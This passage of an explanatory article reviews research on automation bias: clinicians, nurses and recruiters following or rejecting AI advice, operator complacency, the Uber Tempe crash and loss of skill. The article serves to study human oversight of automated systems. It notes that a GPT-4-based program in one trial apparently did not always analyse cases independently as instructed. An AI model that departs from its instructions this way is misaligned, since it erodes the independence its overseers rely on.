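Massimo Ciccozzi, an epidemiologist who co-wrote a letter about the trial, told LaPresse that physicians with more than 10 years' experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. The preprint's abstract doesn't report this, and the claim conflicts with both radiology studies. Only 22 physicians received flawed advice, so splitting them by experience would leave very small groups. Hospitals need better evidence before acting on the claim.

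### Nurses and a red bar

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a much larger experiment, which also had cases without AI. Dane Morey and colleagues showed 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses the vital signs and lab results of 10 patients. The nurses and students rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each patient would soon need emergency care. For some patients, they also saw an AI's prediction, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

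The researchers studied how people cope with good, mediocre and poor predictions. Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. Participants did well by worrying more about the emergency patients than about the others, so a fall of more than 100% presumably means that they ended up more worried about the patients who were fine.

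The AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said "swept everything else away". The AI's notes made little difference, and participants mostly followed the bar even when the notes on the same screen gave evidence against it.

These figures suggest that a terrible prediction harms participants about twice as much as a good one helps them. If the effects are additive, participants would do better with the AI than without it as long as fewer than about a third of its predictions were terrible.

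### When patients' results contradict the program

The nurses judged each patient without learning what happened next. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians catch an AI's mistake when they can see the results of treatment. The AI labelled fictitious patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment, although all of them were equally sensitive. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw how each responded, but they struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

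In the Berlin simulator, an alarm that stayed red showed within a minute that the aid was wrong. In one experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the medicine was moderately effective for everyone, so no single patient's outcome could prove the label wrong. A physician had to compare recovery rates across two groups, and luck makes that harder. Suppose a medicine works for half of all patients and a doctor treats 10 with each label. The "highly sensitive" group will have at least two more recoveries than the other group about a quarter of the time, even though the labels are meaningless. A doctor who already believes the program can easily take this as confirmation.

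### Advice in a hurry

Rosbach and colleagues used the mistakes that a real program made instead of planting errors. The 28 pathology experts who worked with it had a 10-second countdown half of the time. Their estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a sample needs for one kind of genetic test.

The experts switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, in line with wrong advice, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But these mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, either result could be due to chance.

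The study's 7% rate of automation bias comes from these 38 switches. It isn't directly comparable to the 80% error rate of Dratsch's inexperienced readers, because Dratsch and colleagues looked only at cases with wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 by all 560 answers, including those where the program was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. Some of the 38 switches may not be due to the program, because an expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes change her answer without any advice.

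The advice also led experts to correct 29 wrong answers, but it led them to change even more right answers to wrong ones. On average, it still brought their estimates closer to the truth. Which result matters more depends on whether a doctor needs the exact percentage or only needs to know whether the sample is above 25%.

### People also reject good advice

Experiments with planted errors draw attention to doctors who follow wrong advice, but ignoring correct advice also harms patients. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a language model outperformed the doctors who could consult it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it.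 The model's advice could therefore have added up to 16 points to the physicians' scores, but access to it added about two.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players were split into teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the AIs' suggestions, and then gave a final answer. They dropped a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of opportunities and failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9%.

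The AIs misled players more by agreeing with them than by disagreeing. When one of the AIs agreed with the players' wrong answer, the players failed to switch to a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The AIs' stated confidence would not have helped, because it was almost useless for telling who was right when players and AIs disagreed.

The same players made the opposite mistake, trusting an AI too much, when they had to decide in advance whether to let it answer on its own. They could silence an AI that kept getting questions wrong, but they did so too late 73% of the time and too early only 18% of the time. How much people trust a machine can therefore depend on whether they are handing over a decision or reviewing its answer. The players were confident experts playing for points, and they had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. A tired doctor who sees the advice first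 may well trust it too much.

### When following the advice is sensible

Following wrong advice can result from a good policy, although experiments on automation bias often treat it as a failure of judgement. Suppose a nurse assesses 1,000 patients and would judge 70% of them correctly on her own. A program judges 90% correctly, but she can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

| | Her errors where the program is right (900 patients) | Her errors where it is wrong (100 patients) | Total errors |
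|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Follows nine recommendations in ten | 27 | 93 | 120 |
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When the decision-maker follows nine recommendations in ten, her accuracy on cases where the advice is wrong falls from 70% to 7%, but her total errors fall by 60%. A researcher who reported only the cases with wrong advice would make the advice look disastrous.

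This depends on how serious the errors are. Following the advice removes 243 errors and adds 63, so it does more harm than good if each new error is more than about four times as bad as each one it prevents. This could happen if, for example, the program fails mainly on rare emergencies.

The nurse may also notice something that counts against a particular recommendation. If there are only two possible answers and the program is right 90% of the time, she should overrule it only when what she sees is more than nine times as likely if the program is wrong as if it is right. If the program is right 70% of the time, evidence just over 2.3 times as likely is enough. Ignoring a slightly odd blood pressure reading may therefore be sensible with the more accurate program but careless with the less accurate one.

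A similar argument applies to numerical estimates. Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure called the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the program estimates 40%, and she settles on 30%, she has moved halfway towards the program's estimate and so given it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, although about 0.5 would be rational if the advice is independent of their own estimate. The experts in their own study gave the program's estimates a weight close to 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, meaning that people shift their estimates towards the program's, but by the 0.5 standard the experts weighted the advice about right.

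They would still sometimes have looked biased. If the true share in this example is 22%, the pathologist's estimate was correctly below the 25% threshold before she saw the advice and wrongly above it afterwards. Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates reduces the typical error by about 29%, so she could be following a very good rule and still be counted as a case of automation bias.

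The argument for deferring to a program is weakest when its advice is easy to check. The nurse in the table can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, but many of the Berlin students could have found the wrong diagnoses by reading a few numbers properly. The argument also depends on people knowing roughly how good the program is, and participants in the experiments often couldn't know that.

### Are planted errors realistic?

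The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A standard rule for estimating a rate from a short run of successes would put the system's accuracy at 11 in 12, or about 92%. Its actual accuracy in the test was 70%. The radiologists trusted the system too much, but the experimenters' opening run of correct suggestions had given them a reason to.

Real programs are often wrong less than 30% of the time. Google's program in the NHS study made the wrong call for about 64 women per 1,000, although its task was not quite the same as the one in Dratsch's study. If inexperienced readers went wrong on 80% of misleading suggestions in both settings, they would make about 240 such errors per 1,000 mammograms at Dratsch's 30% rate and about 50 at Google's. The chatbot trial planted errors in half of its cases, and so did *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM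 Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a way to make physicians more careful. Sánchez warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate.

Planting many errors in the advice may make people look more careful than they usually are. In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early were much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. A radiologist whose program fails once a week gets few reminders that it can be wrong. Experiments like these probably overestimate how many errors wrong advice causes in total, because they include so much of it, but they may underestimate how likely a person is to follow any one wrong recommendation.

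The cases can be unrealistic too. Test sets usually contain far more disease than a normal day's work, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that seeing more cancers than usual may unconsciously change how readily a radiologist flags a possible cancer. Online tests also put no patients at risk. *Do as AI say*, which tested physicians on eight cases, acknowledges that a web-based tool captures the risk of a decision poorly. Physicians might check advice more carefully if a patient's life depended on it.

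### How accurate does the advice have to be?

If people follow most advice, right or wrong, a hospital needs to know how accurate a program must be to keep their errors acceptably low. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to calculate this. In the basic model, a nurse makes an error only when the program is wrong and she follows it:

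error = reliance × (1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the program's accuracy, and reliance is the share of its recommendations that she follows. Reliance rises with the program's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with her experience. For a nurse with no experience doing complex work, Tajima's figures give

error = (0.671 + 0.301*A*) × (1 − *A*)

At 89.4% accuracy, the nurse follows about 94% of recommendations and her error rate is just under 10%. The table shows the accuracy required for other targets and nurses.

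| | Errors below 5% | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| No experience, simple task | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Tajima took the data on reliance from three experiments in which 3,502 people recruited online, rather than nurses, used a program to predict whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and difficulty instead of estimating them from those data, and therefore describes the thresholds as illustrations that still need testing with nurses.

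The required accuracy of 89.4% would nevertheless change little under different assumptions, because the modelled novice follows nearly every recommendation. A nurse who followed all of them would need a program with 90% accuracy to keep her errors to 10%. The model assumes that the novice is always right when she overrules the program. If she were right only 60% of those times, the required accuracy would rise to 91.7%.

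Catching the program's mistakes makes a much bigger difference. If novices followed wrong recommendations half as often as they do in the model, the accuracy needed to keep errors on complex tasks below 20% would fall from 77.9% to 51.6%. Ignoring correct advice also causes errors. In this model, an experienced nurse on a simple task follows only about 57% of a perfect program's recommendations. If she is right 80% of the time when she decides for herself, 8.6% of her decisions are still wrong, and no improvement to the program can reduce that.

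The speed-dating data also bear on Zerilli and colleagues' claim that good but imperfect tools are the most dangerous. In one experiment, participants agreed with the program about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. Reliance rose so slowly that in Tajima's model a more accurate program always leads to fewer errors. But the participants used the program briefly, whereas Zerilli and colleagues are worried about professionals who have relied on one for months.

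Missing Tajima's threshold isn't enough reason for a hospital to reject a program, because the model starts from a target error rate and doesn't account for how well the nurse would do alone. Suppose a novice nurse is right in 60% of complex cases and the program in 80%. With its advice she would be wrong about 22% of the time, more than twice the 10% target, but without it she would be wrong 40% of the time. If she follows right and wrong advice equally often, the program reduces her errors whenever it is more accurate than she is, however often she follows it. If she follows right advice more often than wrong advice, even a program slightly less accurate than she is can help.

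## Does human monitoring weaken as machines improve?

If people's checking falls off much faster than Tajima's model assumes, a better program can leave more errors uncorrected.

Suppose a hospital uses a program that is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, so 4% of decisions are wrong. The hospital then buys a program that is wrong in only 5% of cases. The reviewer finds so little to correct that her attention drifts, and she catches only 10% of the errors. Now 4.5% of decisions are wrong, slightly more than before the upgrade.

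In general, an upgrade makes the team worse if

new *e* × (1 − new *c*) > old *e* × (1 − old *c*)

where *e* is the program's error rate and *c* is the reviewer's catch rate. In the example, the share of errors that get past her rises from 40% to 90%, or 2.25 times. To make up for that, the program's error rate would have to fall by the same factor, to about 4.4%.

The table shows how many errors she has to catch to keep wrong decisions at 4%.

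| Program's error rate | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 8% | 50% |
| 6% | 33% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 4% or less | None |

Once the program's error rate falls below 4%, the hospital is better off than it was at the start, even if nobody checks the program's output. Before that point, the reviewer can check much less carefully without doing harm, as long as her attention doesn't drop sharply after a small improvement in the program.

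A reviewer who stops checking also stops overruling correct answers. If she used to wrongly overrule 1% of the first program's correct answers, the original error rate was 4.9%, and the upgrade does reduce errors.

A lot depends on how far the catch rate falls as the program improves, and there are good reasons to expect some fall. A reviewer who sees 100 cases a day has about five errors a day to find if the program is wrong 5% of the time, but only one every two working weeks if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. She probably has other work that visibly needs doing, and checking can start to feel like wasted effort.

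### The work that automation leaves behind

By the early 1980s, many industrial plants ran automatically, with an operator in the control room to watch the system and take over if it failed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement could make the operator's job harder.

Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators therefore get the hardest cases with the least practice. An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand makes few moves, and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant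 needs unusual handling.

The operator also has to act before he knows what is going on. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person watching an automatic plant has no such time when something suddenly fails.

Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

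Bainbridge's most pessimistic point is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject. She concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." This seems too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, as it was for the Berlin students.

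She reaches the odd conclusion that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Her paper is mainly an argument, though, and contains no measurements of how attention changes as a machine improves. A plant manager can't tell from a half-hour limit on watching for rare events whether a machine that fails once a month gets less attention than one that fails once a week.

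### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main set-up, they simultaneously kept a target centred by hand, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that checked for aircraft faults.

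The system missed some of the faults, which participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, its reliability stayed either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. When supervising the system was their only task, participants detected its failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference.

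*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults supervised a system that watched four meters, with 16 faults every 10 minutes. The system caught 14 of them at its most reliable and nine at its least. When it caught a fault, a red light came on and the system corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

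After the first 40 minutes, people with the changeable system were catching more than 80% of the faults the system missed, while people with the constant system still caught few. Both groups had the same number of missed faults to find on average, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers did not find that better machines get less attention. How well people monitored the constant system did not differ significantly between those whose system caught 14 faults in 16 and those whose system caught only nine, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Each of these subgroups probably had only six people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. If both subgroups had caught 40% of the faults that the system missed, people with the better system would still have done much better overall, leaving 1.2 faults uncorrected every 10 minutes compared with 4.2 for those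 with the worse one.

The experiment is stronger evidence that people stop watching a machine whose behaviour doesn't change. That could still be a problem for good machines, if a mature product fails at a low and steady rate. However, even the better system missed one fault in eight, far more than most people would tolerate in an aircraft. The researchers thought complacency might also matter with systems that are more than 99% reliable, but they didn't test one.

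Competing tasks seem to have mattered at least as much as boredom, since the same kind of monitoring was easy when people had nothing else to do. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about the limit Bainbridge gives, so monitoring may not stay easy for a whole shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, so practice is unlikely to solve the problem when people have other tasks.

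### Recruiters who knew how good the program was

Nobody in these two flight experiments had to decide whether careful checking was worth the effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* treats that decision as central to the problem. In his model, a recruiter can either follow a program's advice effortlessly or make an effort and get the right answer herself.

Suppose a recruiter checks a program's advice on CVs only when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the program has a 15% chance of being wrong on each CV, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. If the chance is 8%, she checks none and makes mistakes on 8% of them. Further improvement then helps, since a program that is wrong on 2% of CVs leaves her with mistakes on only 2%. The recruiter and the program therefore make the most mistakes together when the program is just accurate enough for her to stop checking.

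The model exaggerates the drop because it assumes that effort always produces the right answer. Dell'Acqua says he made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple. If a careful recruiter would still be wrong on 10% of CVs, relying instead on a program that is wrong on 8% would be an improvement.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 freelance recruiters, who were mostly American and charged about $40 an hour on average. Each judged 44 job applicants only on mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave the recruiters no program, a weaker one, a better one or an almost perfect one, and told those who got one how accurate it was. He excluded the first 12 applications, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention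 check, leaving 5,184 judgements.

The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without a program.

| Program's stated accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the better program spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, but about as long as recruiters with no program, so it is hard to say that the better program made them less attentive. The weaker program seems to have made recruiters work harder than usual, perhaps because they had to compare doubtful advice with their own opinion. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, didn't differ significantly.

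The evidence that the weaker program led to better decisions is thin. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a 10-point score that took the recruiters' confidence into account. The group with the weaker program scored about 0.2 points higher, a borderline significant difference (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker program's benefit. Dell'Acqua registered his hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the paper is a manuscript with no journal listed.

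The recruiters also overruled the better program too often, which was probably a bigger problem. Anyone who accepted all of its advice would have been right about 85% of the time, while the people who used it were right 74% of the time, so they must have rejected correct advice considerably more often than they caught wrong advice. An employer who wanted better decisions would have gained far more by persuading recruiters to defer to this program than by giving them a worse one.

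### The crash in Tempe

An inattentive recruiter may interview the wrong person, but Uber relied on a human operator to prevent collisions when it tested self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, describes a collision during one of these tests, in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes when a 49-year-old woman began to push a bicycle across the road in front of it, away from any crosswalk.

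| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
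| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The software had detected her in plenty of time, but each time it reclassified her it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

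Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn her when it began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and by then braking could no longer do so.

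The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her less hard.

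She could respond quickly to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The fatal failure came with only a fifth of a second's warning, so she would have had to notice it herself, like the participants who had to spot a fault while the green light stayed on.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

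The second protection was having two operators in each of Uber's test cars, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, so it had reason to know that their attention was slipping.

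The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety culture led to several contributing factors. It called long periods of distraction a typical effect of complacency, and said that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure.

One crash can't establish that trend, and some people would watch television in any dull job. But the software drove well enough for the habit to last. Someone who spent a third of an ordinary drive looking at a phone would probably have had a fright or a collision before long. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. That experience made watching the road seem unnecessary, even though the software couldn't deal with a woman walking across it.

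### Does supervised driving reduce crashes?

Many ordinary cars now come with partial automation, which can steer and adjust their speed while the driver supervises. A supervisor has to prevent a minimum share of the car's potential crashes before the arrangement is as safe as ordinary driving:

catch rate needed = 1 − (drivers' crash rate ÷ the car's crash rate without supervision)

Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. If a partly automated car would have 40 without human intervention, its driver would have to prevent 90% of them just to match ordinary driving. At 12,500 miles a year, she would face one such emergency every two years.

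If engineers cut the car's crash rate from 40 to eight, the driver would need to prevent only half of its crashes to match ordinary driving, but the emergencies would come 10 years apart. Probably no one could stay ready for that long. If the rate fell below four, the car would be safer than ordinary driving even without her. Figures for driverless taxis suggest that they are that safe, but this is little evidence about supervised cars, which may still depend on a driver who has stopped watching.

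Crash investigations show that some drivers of partially automated cars stop watching the road. The NTSB blamed driver inattention and overreliance on automation for crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. But investigators study crashes that happened, and partial automation may have prevented others that nobody recorded. A regulator therefore can't tell from a few bad crashes whether partial automation reduces the total number.

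Simple crash rates, such as the Tesla figures that Woods cites, are not much better, partly because drivers may use these features mostly on easy roads. A fair comparison would use similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with the feature on and off.

It would also have to separate the effect of partial automation from that of emergency braking, since one car can have both. With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes. The driver stays in practice, and the computer doesn't get bored. Volvo's simulation suggests that emergency braking might have saved the woman in Tempe, so if cars with both features crash less, the braking may account for most of the reduction.

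### Losing the skill to take over

Even an attentive supervisor may do badly if she has forgotten how to do the job. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies to doctors too. The study that Bengio and colleagues cite looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. It compared examinations done without AI support before and after doctors had become used to having it, and found that they became worse at finding tumours unaided within months of getting the support.

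A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the program from everything else that changed. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the clinics may have been busier. If doctors could choose when to use the program, they may have kept it for the patients they were most worried about, which would leave fewer growths in the unaided examinations. A stronger study would give the program to a random half of the doctors, then take it away and test all the doctors.

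Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have become used to a prompt on the screen and searched less carefully when it wasn't there. That habit might disappear after a few days without the program, but a lost skill would probably take longer to recover. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks of unaided work would help show which had happened.

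The practical harm depends on how often doctors have to work unaided. Suppose doctors who have never used a program find growths in 270 of every 1,000 patients. With the program they find them in 300, but once they are used to it, they find them in only 220 when it is unavailable. Patients would be worse off overall only if the program were unavailable for more than 37.5% of examinations, and few hospitals have equipment that unreliable.

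Lost skill would do more damage if it also reduced the 300. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths will miss more of those the program overlooks, even when it is working. Improvements in the program could hide this for years, because the total number of growths found might keep rising while the doctor contributed less. The hospital would discover how much skill she had lost only when it tested her without the program, or when the program failed.

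The doctors in such studies had at least learned to work alone first. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. A doctor who trains with a program from her first week may also never acquire the skills to work alone. A before-and-after study can't measure this effect, because she never worked without the program.

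## Which arrangements reduce over-reliance?

A hospital that wants its doctors to catch more of a program's mistakes can change when they see its advice, what the advice looks like, or which cases they see at all. Many of these changes make people more sceptical, and a sceptical doctor also refuses more correct advice. She catches a larger share of the program's errors (*c*), but she also spoils a larger share of its correct answers (*f*). The change therefore reduces errors only if the program is wrong often enough:

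*e* > rise in *f* ÷ (rise in *c* + rise in *f*)

Suppose a change leads a reviewer to catch an extra 20% of a program's errors and to overrule an extra 2% of its correct answers. The change reduces total errors only if the program is wrong in more than 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%, of cases. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer corrects 10 more errors in every 1,000 cases but introduces 19 new ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

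A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. With AI advice, the usual version requires people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

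Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people online a series of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but it misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient.

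| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice, but they hardly changed the overall score. The averages imply that when the advice was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% with a forcing step. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the forcing steps reduced reliance on correct suggestions. By the formula, the steps would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI in this study was wrong 25% of the time, so the steps could reduce errors only slightly.

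The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the share of people who followed wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. People also found the forcing steps more complex to use.

Professionals may behave differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's results from the start, and eight had to record their own findings before seeing them. On the findings that experts tend to agree about, those who decided first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the others, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, against 96%. With so few radiologists,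 these gaps could be due to chance, but they follow the same pattern as the results on meals. Over all findings, accuracy was 90% for the radiologists who decided first, 91% for the others, and 94% for the AI alone.

Deciding first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers, possibly because the radiologists barely used the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI, so they avoided some of its mistakes mostly by ignoring it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed.

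Physicians changed their minds much more readily in the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Those who decided first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it, while those who had it from the start scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that had the AI from the start scored about nine points higher, a significant difference.

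These physicians may have used the AI's second opinion because of how it was presented. The AI compared its assessment with the physician's and criticised both, and the physician then had to keep or revise each answer. The veterinary radiologists saw only a list of findings with confidence scores. However, Everett and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong advice, so their trial is weaker evidence about whether physicians resist bad advice than about whether they use good advice.

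They also noticed a flaw that a hospital could easily copy. The physicians pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The program was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. To keep the two opinions independent, the hospital should record the program's answer before entering the doctor's.

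Forcing steps don't always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the bias the AI introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that people can reject advice that rests on bad reasons. But a plausible explanation can make wrong advice more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people check advice when the benefit is worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice was easier than solving the problem.

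An arrow pointing to a loose wire meets this condition, because a mechanic can look at the wire. A coloured patch on a mammogram usually doesn't, because it only shows where the program found something suspicious, and the radiologist still has to judge the tissue herself.

Results from medical imaging are discouraging. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of answers without AI, 75% when they saw an AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also saw its segmentation, a map of the structures it had identified in the image. The researchers chose ambiguous outputs, so these figures don't show that the AI is harmful in general, but the extra detail made the optometrists less accurate in the cases where they most needed to question the AI.

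In the pilot study reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists were wrong 72% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even though they often looked at a heatmap, sometimes before looking at the suggestion. The researchers tested explanations and an attempt to influence the radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand, but errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

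An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Some had no help, some saw only an AI's answer, and others saw its answer with a correct or an incorrect explanation. Incorrect explanations for correct answers made people perform worse both with the AI and when they later worked alone, because they had learned the wrong rules. A hospital that checked only whether a program's diagnoses were right would miss this problem. Language models pose a particular risk because they can give a fluent reason that has little to do with how they reached the answer.

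A more demanding kind of explanation breaks the machine's reasoning into steps that a person can check one at a time. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people checking factual claims. One claim was that a treaty extended world trade rules to services and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. The AI split this into three smaller claims and supplied documents for each. People who worked through the steps did better when the AI's conclusion was misleading, but they did no better overall and relied on the AI less. People did worse when they also had to judge how useful each document was, probably because the task had become too tiring.

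### Flags instead of instructions

A program can also leave the decision open. It might flag a scan as needing a closer look, for example, without giving a diagnosis.
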